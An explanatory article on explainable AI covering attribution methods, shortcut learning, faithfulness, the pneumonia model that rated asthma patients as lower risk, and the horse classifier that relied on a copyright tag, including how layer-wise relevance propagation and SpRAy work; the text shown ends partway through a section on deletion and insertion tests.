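# What explanations of AI model decisions are for and what they reveal

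## What an explanation of a model's decision is, and what people want it for

An explanation of an AI model's decision is an account of what produced it: which parts of the input mattered, which rule applied, or which internal steps the model took. People need such accounts because the rules of most modern AI systems are fitted to examples by a training procedure, not written by developers. The result may be a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which nobody can understand just by reading it. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that tries to recover a usable account. Developers want explanations to find faults, companies to defend what their systems do, applicants to challenge a refusal, doctors to decide whether to follow a recommendation, and scientists to learn about a disease or a molecule. An explanation that satisfies one group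 can be useless to another.

### How a classifier reaches a score

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. It works from features, which are items of input such as a pixel, a word or a person's income. The model combines the features into a score, and a cut-off turns the score into a decision. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the scores fit the known answers in the training data as well as possible.

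In the simplest case the model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose that a lender uses this invented formula, with income in thousands of euros a year, and lends when the score is above zero:

score = 0.05 × income − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.1 × years at address − 1.0

An applicant earns 30,000 euros, has missed two payments and has lived at the same address for four years.

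| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Weight × value | Average applicant | Weight × distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 0.05 | 30 | +1.5 | 40 | −0.5 |
| Missed payments | −0.8 | 2 | −1.6 | 0.5 | −1.2 |
| Years at address | 0.1 | 4 | +0.4 | 6 | −0.2 |

The three products of weight and value add up to 0.3. Subtracting the constant 1.0 gives −0.7, so the lender refuses. A list of contributions like this is called an attribution, and it scores each feature by how much it counted towards one output. A counterfactual explanation instead names a change that would have reversed the refusal. With one missed payment instead of two, the score would have been 0.1 and the lender would have agreed. An extra 15,000 euros of income would also have reversed the refusal.

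Even here, there are two answers to how much income counted. Multiplying weight by value, income helped the applicant by 1.5 points, but measured against the average applicant, it hurt by 0.5. Both columns are correct arithmetic, but the first compares the applicant with someone who has no income, and the second with a typical customer. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) states that SHAP, a widely used attribution method, reduces to the second calculation for any linear model. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that explanations are almost never unique.

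### Why test accuracy does not show which features a model used

Developers usually judge a classifier on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but weren't used in training. Accuracy is the share of these examples that the model gets right, and it doesn't show how the model got them right.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, the moons were always at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. A model could therefore tell them apart by shape, by counting white pixels or by location, and held-out pictures with the same layout could not show which rule it had learned. A standard neural network did very well on such pictures, but its performance fell to guessing when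 the researchers broke the link between shape and position, which showed that it had learned location.

The same thing can happen with ordinary tables of numbers. In *Performance is not enough*, Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023) generated data with three closely correlated inputs and an outcome that depends on the first and, more weakly, on the second, but not on the third. They fitted a linear model, a decision tree, a neural network and a random forest (which pools the answers of many decision trees). All four accounted for 72.9% of the variation in the test outcomes, with the same typical error. Yet the tree used only the first input, while the forest used all three, because the third is correlated with the first and can stand in for it. Biecek and colleagues designed the data and controlled the random settings to get this match, so their result shows that such ties can happen, but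 not how often they do.

Evidence from realistic systems suggests that models often perform equally well while working differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained image, language and medical-record models repeatedly, varying arbitrary choices such as the random seed that sets a network's starting numbers. Versions that did equally well on held-out data behaved differently on stress tests, inputs designed to probe for a particular weakness. Across 24 datasets, Thackshanaramana compared pairs of models that gave the same predictions and found that their SHAP rankings of the features agreed poorly in 35.4% of the comparisons. In one example, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the attribution puts prior convictions first for one model and age first for the other. This need not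 be an error in SHAP, because the models may reach the same prediction in different ways. For instance, a model built from decision trees can represent a joint effect that a linear model cannot, such as education having a larger benefit for people with experience.

### Artefacts, shortcuts and unreasonable criteria

An artefact is something in the training data that happens to accompany the right answer. A shortcut is a model's reliance on an artefact instead of the evidence the task is about, such as when an image classifier recognises horses by a copyright tag on the photographs.

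Whether a correlation is accidental depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of sorting pictures of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. If only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, the link between the signature and waterbirds comes from how the data was collected. Water in the background is a harder case, because waterbirds do spend their time near water. A model that relies on the background is still taking a shortcut if its task is to classify birds by their own characteristics, and it will struggle with a landbird photographed by a lake. If the task were to classify birds by habitat, the model should rely on the background rather than the bird's body.

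Judging a criterion unreasonable takes knowledge of the subject, which no explanation method supplies. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution to a task is "in the eye of the beholder". D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink around the lesions. A heatmap, which shows attributions as colours over an image's pixels, could show that the ink affected the classification. But to see why that is a problem, someone has to know that doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they already considered cancerous. The ink reflects the doctors' judgement, and it will be missing when the model is supposed to help them reach that judgement.

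### Kinds of account

In everyday speech, people use "explanation" and "justification" interchangeably. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) uses "justification" to mean the reasons why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was reached. The lender above could justify its refusal by pointing to the applicant's heavy debts. That might be an excellent reason, but it wouldn't explain the refusal, because the lender's formula doesn't take debt into account.

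An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, such as interventions, which deliberately change the input or the model's internals. For example, they delete the words that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. Different tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and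 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. The lending formula is an interpretable model, simple enough for a person to read its rule directly. A model that nobody can read is usually given a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after training. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) note in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that such procedures don't limit the model's complexity or require its owner to disclose it. However, the explanation can misrepresent how the model makes its decisions.

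Researchers disagree about whether interpretable models escape this problem. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) treat faithfulness as holding by construction in such models. Jacovi and Goldberg regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking. Their example is attention weights, numbers inside a language model that some researchers read as a record of which words mattered, until later work cast doubt on that reading. The disagreement narrows when we consider how much of the calculation a person is reading. Three weights and a constant are the lender's whole rule, whereas attention weights are one part of a much longer computation.

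Finally, explanations differ in scope. Most post hoc explanations cover a single decision, while others describe the whole model's behaviour. According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a farmer deciding when to plant may need an explanation of one forecast, while a government body setting water policy may need a view of the whole forecasting model. A linear model applies the same weights to every case, so explaining one decision differs little from explaining the model. In a complex model, a feature can decide one case and be irrelevant to the next, and even many explanations of single decisions can miss a rule that applies only to cases nobody examined.

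### Five purposes

Developers and auditors use explanations to check a model for faults, so faithfulness matters most, and they need explanations for enough cases to include those where the model goes wrong. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, add that developers want full detail, including the evidence against an output, whereas a medical regulator may care more about patterns across many patients than about individual ones. Even a baffling explanation is useful for checking a model, because it may be the first sign that the model relies on a shortcut.

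Organisations that deploy a model, such as banks and hospitals, have to justify its outputs. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes managers who use explanations to do this with clients and customers. Such an explanation has to link the output to a standard the audience accepts, such as a lending policy or a clinical guideline. How closely it must also match the true cause depends on the stakes. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, think an acceptable and plausible answer may serve a user puzzled by a service robot's behaviour better than the true one. They insist on the true reason for accident investigations and legal compliance.

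People affected by a decision may want to contest it, and some readings of European data-protection law give them a right to an explanation. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) proposes that an explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the output, or why two similar-looking cases came out differently. An applicant who learns that two missed payments led to the rejection can check whether the lender's record is right. For this purpose, the explanation has to be faithful for the individual case and identify something the person can dispute. Advice on what to change serves a different purpose. Moshkovitz and colleagues observe that a counterfactual can be perfectly faithful but practically useless, for example when it involves changing a person's age or race. Such a counterfactual could still be exactly the evidence of discrimination an applicant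 needs to contest the decision.

Doctors and other users want to know when to rely on an output, so an explanation has to help them tell right outputs from wrong ones. It can do this without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, so better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful. A developer who took the same highlights as a guide to the model's reasoning would look for faults in words that played no part in it.

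Scientists may care less about a model's prediction than about the pattern behind it, such as an unknown association between a gene and a disease. They need a faithful explanation of a model that has captured the real pattern. A faithful explanation of the random forest fitted by Biecek and colleagues would show that the forest uses the third input, but a scientist who concluded that this input helps produce the outcome would be wrong.

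Better methods might ease some of these conflicts, but others come from opposed interests. Bordt and colleagues contrast cooperative settings, such as debugging, in which everybody wants the most informative explanation, with adversarial ones, such as a refused loan. A bank that expects the applicant to use the explanation against it has no incentive to reveal how the model works. It can also choose among many post hoc explanations of the same decision and present the one that is hardest to challenge. Even if no bank has done this, the possibility is a reason against letting the party whose decision is in dispute choose the method.

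### What practitioners report

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Of the 43 respondents, they excluded nine who had worked only with interpretable models, leaving 34. Respondents could name several goals, and 58.8% named understanding patterns in data, 58.8% enhancing trust, 52.9% debugging and improving models, and 8.8% (three people) complying with regulations. None of the reported goals was contesting a decision. "Enhancing trust" is a looser aim than deciding when to rely on a model, since more trust in a faulty model makes matters worse.

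When asked about difficulties, 44.1% of respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The same share had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which Jacovi and Goldberg argue measures plausibility, and 35.3% had used a quantitative metric. Nearly a quarter had not evaluated correctness, some of them because the explanations matched their expectations. More respondents chose a method for its ease of use (52.9%) or popularity (47.1%) than for the rigorous research behind it (29.4%). Even so, about three quarters said the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately.

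The sample is small, 70.6% of it came from academia, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge. The percentages are better read as a description of these 34 people than as estimates for the profession. The research literature offers practitioners limited help. The same team had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. By its count, 77% proposed a new method, 56% tested faithfulness, only 11% included a study with human users, and only 11% formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve. These figures reflect what the papers claim, and the model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a small hand-checked sample.

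## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as lower risk

Experts can recognize a dangerous pattern that does not show up in a model's accuracy scores, even though their knowledge cannot show that an explanation is faithful. They did so in the mid-1990s, when researchers in Pittsburgh and elsewhere trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the aim as cutting costs by finding patients who could safely stay out of hospital.

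The records covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each record had 46 features, including age, blood pressure, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients died. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model, trained on 9,847 of the patients and tested on the other 4,352. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Among the 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

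One of the eight was a rule learner, which produces if-then rules that a doctor can read. One rule predicted low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that the rule learner also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals admitted asthma patients at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help faster. The 2015 paper states the intensive-care explanation as fact, while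 the 2017 account presents it as the doctors' best guess. None of the 46 features recorded treatment, so no model trained on them could separate the effect of asthma from that of the care.

### Why the team rejected the neural network

The most accurate model was a neural network. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the bad outcome above a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one pneumonia dataset the network's AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but on the 14,199 patients its lead was only about 0.02. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum, like the lender's formula, and converts it into a probability.

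The team nevertheless judged the network too risky for patients and used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct this by changing one weight. They could also have fixed the asthma problem in the network, for instance by retraining it without asthma patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, they rejected the network because nobody could see what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have rated them as low risk too, which could have led to them being sent home.

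The gap between 0.86 and 0.77 makes readable models look worse than they were, because it mostly reflects one weak model, logistic regression. The figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which tested models on 686 patients and counted severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as well as deaths. In the same test, the rule learner reached 0.851, close to the network's 0.863. Logistic regression scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 cases but only 0.774 when trained on 1,601, and the researchers suspected that their method of selecting variables caused the drop.

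### A model made of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a generalized additive model, a type that statisticians had introduced in the 1980s. The lender's formula gives each feature a single weight, so every extra year or euro counts the same. A generalized additive model gives each feature a curve instead. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, point out that the curves can take any shape, but a person can still read them because the model only adds them up. The 2015 version also includes a few terms for pairs of features:

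score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant that sets the average risk, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and fᵢⱼ is the joint effect of features i and j. The score is the logarithm of the odds of death, so the probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). A score of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk. A body temperature above 41.5°C adds one point or more to the score, and one point raises a 10% risk to about 23%. Age matters less, and its contribution rises from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to 0.35 for those over 85.

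The training procedure builds the curves from many small decision trees. It then searches for pairs of features that account for what the curves miss, and it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. One of them combines age and cancer, because cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients. The whole model consists of 56 graphs, one for each of the 46 curves and 10 pairs.

It was also the most accurate model in the comparison, with an AUC of 0.857, against 0.849 for boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it), 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. Making the model readable did not reduce accuracy here, though the differences are small and the comparison did not include a neural network.

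The asthma problem is visible in the model's asthma graph, which has one value for patients without asthma and a lower, negative one for patients with it. An editor can delete the asthma term or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk score. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one leaves the overall level of predicted risk about right.

The other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more intensive care. The rule learner had not revealed either pattern, but Caruana believes that the neural network had learned such patterns too, which suggests that the team was right to worry about it. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. No patient had a recorded rate in that range, because the database stored normal values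 as zero, the same code it used for missing ones.

Reading every graph becomes impractical as models grow. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They suggest sorting the terms by how much each contributes to a particular patient's score. This explains individual predictions exactly, but a harmful term could go unnoticed if it rarely ranks near the top.

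### The same pattern for an insurer and for a hospital

Caruana says that whether the model is correct depends on what people use it for. An insurer that wants to forecast deaths under the usual care should keep the asthma term, which makes the forecast more accurate because asthma patients who receive that care die less often. But a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know how likely a patient is to die if sent home.

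The records could not show how patients would fare at home, because every patient in them had been admitted. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this in 1997 and stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption can fail for asthma patients, whose risk may be low only because of the hospital care.

A model that relied on the surgical ink in the skin-cancer images would lose accuracy as soon as a clinic photographed unmarked skin. The asthma pattern, by contrast, would remain accurate in any new hospital that treated asthma patients urgently. It would fail only when doctors acted on the model and sent those patients home. Testing on held-out data would not reveal this problem, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients.

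Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal in 2024 that every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the intended use. He was giving an experienced researcher's impression, not a count.

### Whether the repair works

Deleting the asthma term changes one graph and leaves the other 55 unchanged. Any part of the effect that the model attributes to features correlated with asthma remains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that asthma lowers the score by 0.3 and wheezing lowers it by 0.1 because many wheezing patients have asthma. After the asthma term is deleted, a wheezing asthma patient still gets the 0.1 reduction. The real model may have a similar problem, since Caruana lists an obstructed airway among the features that lower the predicted risk in the 2022 talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*.

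Removing asthma from the data and retraining could be worse, because the model could still give asthma patients lower scores, but no graph would be labeled "asthma". One of the 46 features counts how many of ten listed conditions, including asthma, a patient has. The count and the other nine conditions are therefore enough to work out whether the patient has asthma. An additive model could subtract a fixed amount for every disease in the count and add it back through the terms for the other nine, which would lower the score only for asthma patients. Caruana and colleagues don't report retraining without asthma, so this is only a possibility, but they do warn that removing a feature and retraining would change the graphs of correlated features.

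For this reason Caruana advises developers to leave suspect features in during training and edit their terms afterwards. The asthma term then absorbs much of the effect, where an editor can find it. This is sound advice, but it doesn't tell the editor what the new value should be. Zero would mean asthma makes no difference, but the doctors believed it raises the risk. Developers can't estimate the right value from the data, because it contains no asthma patients who were sent home.

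The usual accuracy test can't confirm the repair either. The edit removes a pattern that holds among the test patients, so the model's AUC may well fall even if the model has become safer. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed a more suitable test, which would give the model to some randomly chosen doctors and not to others, then compare how the two groups' patients fare and how many patients each group treats at home.

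### Rudin's argument and the objections to it

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the general case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a post hoc explanation of a black box, a model nobody can read, cannot match the model's outputs in every case. If it did, people could use the explanation as a readable model and wouldn't need the black box. So the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and its users don't know which ones.

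Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. When the features are meaningful, many models often fit the data about equally well, and she expects some of them to be simple. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. Doctors already use something like an interpretable model for pneumonia. According to *Hospital Admission Patterns in Adult Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, US guidelines recommend the Pneumonia Severity Index, which sorts patients into five risk classes and suggests treating those in the lowest two at home.

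One objection is that accuracy also protects patients. Cooper and colleagues argued in 2005 that even small improvements in prediction could bring significant gains when a disease is common and costly. Rudin's proposal avoids a direct conflict because it applies only where a readable model performs equally well, but this leaves open what a hospital should do when the black box is more accurate.

Another objection is that people can read a model and still miss its faults. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a readable rule-based model, warns that the rules may reflect bias or measurement artefacts and that experts need to check them. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors believed, and a wrong rule that agreed with their beliefs would probably have gone unnoticed.

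Post hoc methods might also have caught the asthma problem in the neural network. With only 46 features, a developer could switch asthma on and off in the patients' records and see how the network's predictions changed. That would work for a suspected feature, but harmful combinations of features would be harder to rule out, and correcting the network would still mean retraining it. I find Rudin's case strongest here, where the choice is between a neural network trained on tabular data and an equally accurate model that can be shown as a set of graphs.

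### How much accuracy a readable model costs

The current version of Caruana's model is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), and several recent studies find that it roughly matches boosted trees on tables of data. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on twenty datasets. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, regard the results as strong evidence against a general trade-off between performance and interpretability. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), EBM had the highest average AUC over 40 datasets, at 0.9188, against 0.9174 for LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree program. But EBM did especially well on the 16 synthetic datasets, and the published averages imply that LightGBM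 was ahead by about 0.001 on the 24 real ones.

A medical comparison was just as close. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.8430 for EBM and 0.8440 for TabICL, a tabular foundation model. Such models are large neural networks that are trained in advance on many tables and take a new dataset's training examples as input. EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took more than 19 minutes.

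On a wider range of data, the newest foundation models now predict more accurately than EBMs. The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) compares methods on 51 datasets, and one of its measures, defined in *TabPFN-3* (2026), is the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than a given method's. For EBMs, this gap averaged 14.4% in June 2025 and, according to the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), 20.6% by October 2026. If error means 1 minus the AUC, a 20.6% gap is like the difference between an AUC of 0.90 and one of 0.92. Some of the increase may reflect the larger number of competitors, which had grown to 99 methods and settings.

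Readability explains only a little of this gap, because XGBoost, another boosted-tree program but a black box, trailed the best method by 17.8% on the same leaderboard. Caruana said in the 2022 talk that the trade-off no longer exists for tables. That still holds fairly well when the comparison is with boosted trees, but not when it is with the best foundation models.

The choice of readable model also affects performance. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores on one dataset using a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Logistic regression scored 0.476, a single decision tree, which people can also read, scored 0.844, and XGBoost scored 0.942. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, so developers have to try several on their own data.

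### Why images and language are different

Caruana limits his claim to data in tables, where each column has a fixed meaning. A curve for blood pressure makes sense because blood pressure means the same thing for every patient. The same pixel may show a horse in one photograph and the sky in the next, so a curve for its brightness would not make sense. The meaning of a word also depends on the words around it.

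Adding pairwise terms doesn't solve this. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and recognising an object depends on many pixels together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many features acting together, and that neural networks do better on very large datasets with poorly defined features. Developers therefore mostly use neural networks for images and language, and people usually check those networks with post hoc methods such as heatmaps.

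## The horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

The best-known evidence that a heatmap can expose a shortcut comes from an image classifier with an excellent test score for horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found that it recognised horses partly by a copyright tag, a small mark naming the picture's source, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures.

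Clever Hans was a horse that performed in Berlin in the early 1900s and seemed to be able to do arithmetic. Investigators discovered in 1907 that he was reading the questioner's body language, according to *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020). Researchers now use "Clever Hans" for models that get the right answer by relying on an artefact in the data.

### Two classifiers with the same score for horses

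The pictures came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object, which researchers had used for years to compare classifiers. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied two classifiers. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that describes the edges in small patches of a picture and summarises the patches separately for eight areas, such as the lower left quarter. It then adds up the resulting features with fixed weights, much as the lender's formula does. The other was a neural network trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection, and then adapted to the 20 categories.

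For horses, the Fisher vector classifier reached an average precision of 80.5% and the network 81.6%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain the object above those that don't, with 100% as the maximum. (Over all 20 categories the network was well ahead, by 72.1% to 60.0%.) As in the example of the stars and moons, the test pictures contained the same artefact as the training pictures.

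For one tagged photograph, the network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was brightest in the lower left corner, where the tag was. The tagged pictures all came from one horse-themed website. Lapuschkin and colleagues say the tag had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

They suggest two reasons for the difference. The Fisher vector classifier has separate features for each area of the picture, so it can easily pick up a mark that is always in the same corner. The network had already been trained on ImageNet's pictures of zebras and sorrel horses, so it had probably learned what horses look like. Both reasons are plausible, but the classifiers differ in both design and training data, so comparing them can't show how much each reason contributes.

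### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum to the next layer, usually after replacing a negative sum with zero. LRP goes through the same layers backwards. It starts with the output score for "horse", called relevance, and divides it among the neurons that fed into that output, in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each neuron's relevance among that neuron's inputs, and continues until it reaches the pixels.

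For input i of neuron j, the share is:

relevance passed to i = (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the input's value times its weight, Σᵢ zᵢⱼ is the sum of these products over all the neuron's inputs, and Rⱼ is the neuron's relevance. If an input feeds several neurons, its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them. The total relevance stays the same at each step, so the pixel scores add up to the output score. Anders and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, in which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

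In a made-up example, a neuron has three inputs and no constant term, and it receives 3 points of relevance from the layer above.

| Input | Value | Weight | Contribution | Basic rule | Positive-only rule | Rule used for the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| C | 4 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −2.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Total | | | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

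Under the basic rule, input A gets 1.2 / 1.2 of the 3 points, B gets 0.8 / 1.2, and C gets −2 points because it pushed the neuron's output down. The positive-only rule gives C 0 and divides the points between A and B. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a third rule for their network, which doubles the positive shares and then subtracts 3 points from the inputs with negative contributions, so C gets −3. C's score depends on the rule, even though all three rules conserve the total.

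Conservation therefore doesn't determine which heatmap is right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution method depends on such choices, and that researchers should report them with the heatmap. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between two methods' rankings of the same features was below 0.5.

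The basic rule also produces enormous shares when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero. One variant, LRP-ε, avoids this by adding a small number to the denominator, but loses a little of the total. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP-ε for part of the Fisher vector classifier. They could not trace its patch descriptions back to single pixels, so they spread each patch's relevance evenly over the patch, which made those heatmaps coarser than the network's.

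An input of zero contributes nothing under any of the rules in the table, whatever its weight. If a program stores black as zero, black pixels can never receive relevance. Lapuschkin and colleagues had this problem when they applied LRP to video games with black backgrounds, so for the first layer they switched to a rule based only on the weights.

### Cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a car

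The heatmap led the researchers to suspect that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the copyright tag, and they tested this by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. The network's output barely changed, so the edit had probably not damaged the picture in some general way.

They also tried the reverse, adding the tag to a picture of a sports car they had placed on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse in the picture without the tag, but classified the tagged version as a horse. Since the two versions differed only in the tag, the tag caused the change. The meadow may have helped, though, and the same tag might not be enough to make the classifier label a car in a garage as a horse.

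The edits tested individual pictures, but a comparison across the test set also suggested that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. It detected a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones, while the network did about equally well on both. The comparison is weaker evidence than the edits, because the tagged pictures came from one website and may have been alike in other ways.

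Such a comparison can mislead. For example, both classifiers did better on horse pictures that contained show-jumping hurdles, but Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles, because the network's heatmaps were brightest on the horse and the rider's knees. The hurdle pictures tended to show horses from the front in mid-jump, and that pose could explain why the network did better on them. But the researchers don't report testing the classifiers with the hurdles edited out, so their conclusion about which classifier used the hurdles depends on the heatmaps being faithful.

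### How clustering found a second shortcut

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, and people miss things. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts a large set of heatmaps into groups so that a person only has to inspect a few from each group.

The program first shrinks every heatmap to the same small size, 20 by 20 squares in the main experiments. It then links each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most. A group is a set of heatmaps with many links to each other and few to the rest. To find these groups, the program builds a matrix L = D − W, where W records which heatmaps are linked and D records how many links each one has. Eigenvalues are numbers that summarise a matrix's structure, and L has one eigenvalue equal to zero for each completely separate group. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the researchers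 look for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump to larger ones.

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, SpRAy found four groups:

- a horse, often with a rider
- the tag in upright pictures
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- the tag in wide pictures

SpRAy doesn't label the groups, so a person still has to look at the examples to see what they have in common.

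The method also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked sensible on horses. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had shrunk wide photographs and filled the space above and below by copying the edge pixels outwards. In a photograph of an aeroplane in flight, this produces smooth blue bands. One group of aeroplane heatmaps was brightest on those bands. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing this.

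They again tested the suspicion by changing the pictures, either filling the space with mirrored parts of the photograph, sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise, or cropping the photograph to a square. On average, every alternative lowered the aeroplane score of aeroplane pictures, and random noise lowered it most. In pictures without an aeroplane, bands of a suitable plain colour raised the score. The effect was larger for bands at the top and bottom than for bands at the sides, which makes sense because a camera pointing at the sky usually leaves out the ground. Lapuschkin and colleagues don't think the network relied mainly on the bands, so this shortcut was milder than the one based on the tag.

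Both artefacts had a fairly fixed position, which suits SpRAy because it compares heatmaps square by square. An artefact whose position varies from image to image may be harder for it to find.

### Deletion tests

Cutting out the tag tested a suspicion about one part of one picture. Deletion tests apply the same idea to a whole heatmap. A program removes pixels in order of their heatmap scores, highest first, and records how quickly the model's output falls. If the heatmap is faithful, the output should fall quickly.

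An insertion test runs in the other direction. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, describe a version that starts from a blank or blurred reference picture and puts the original pixels back, again starting with the highest scores:

insertion score = average over all steps of (output at that step − output for the reference picture)

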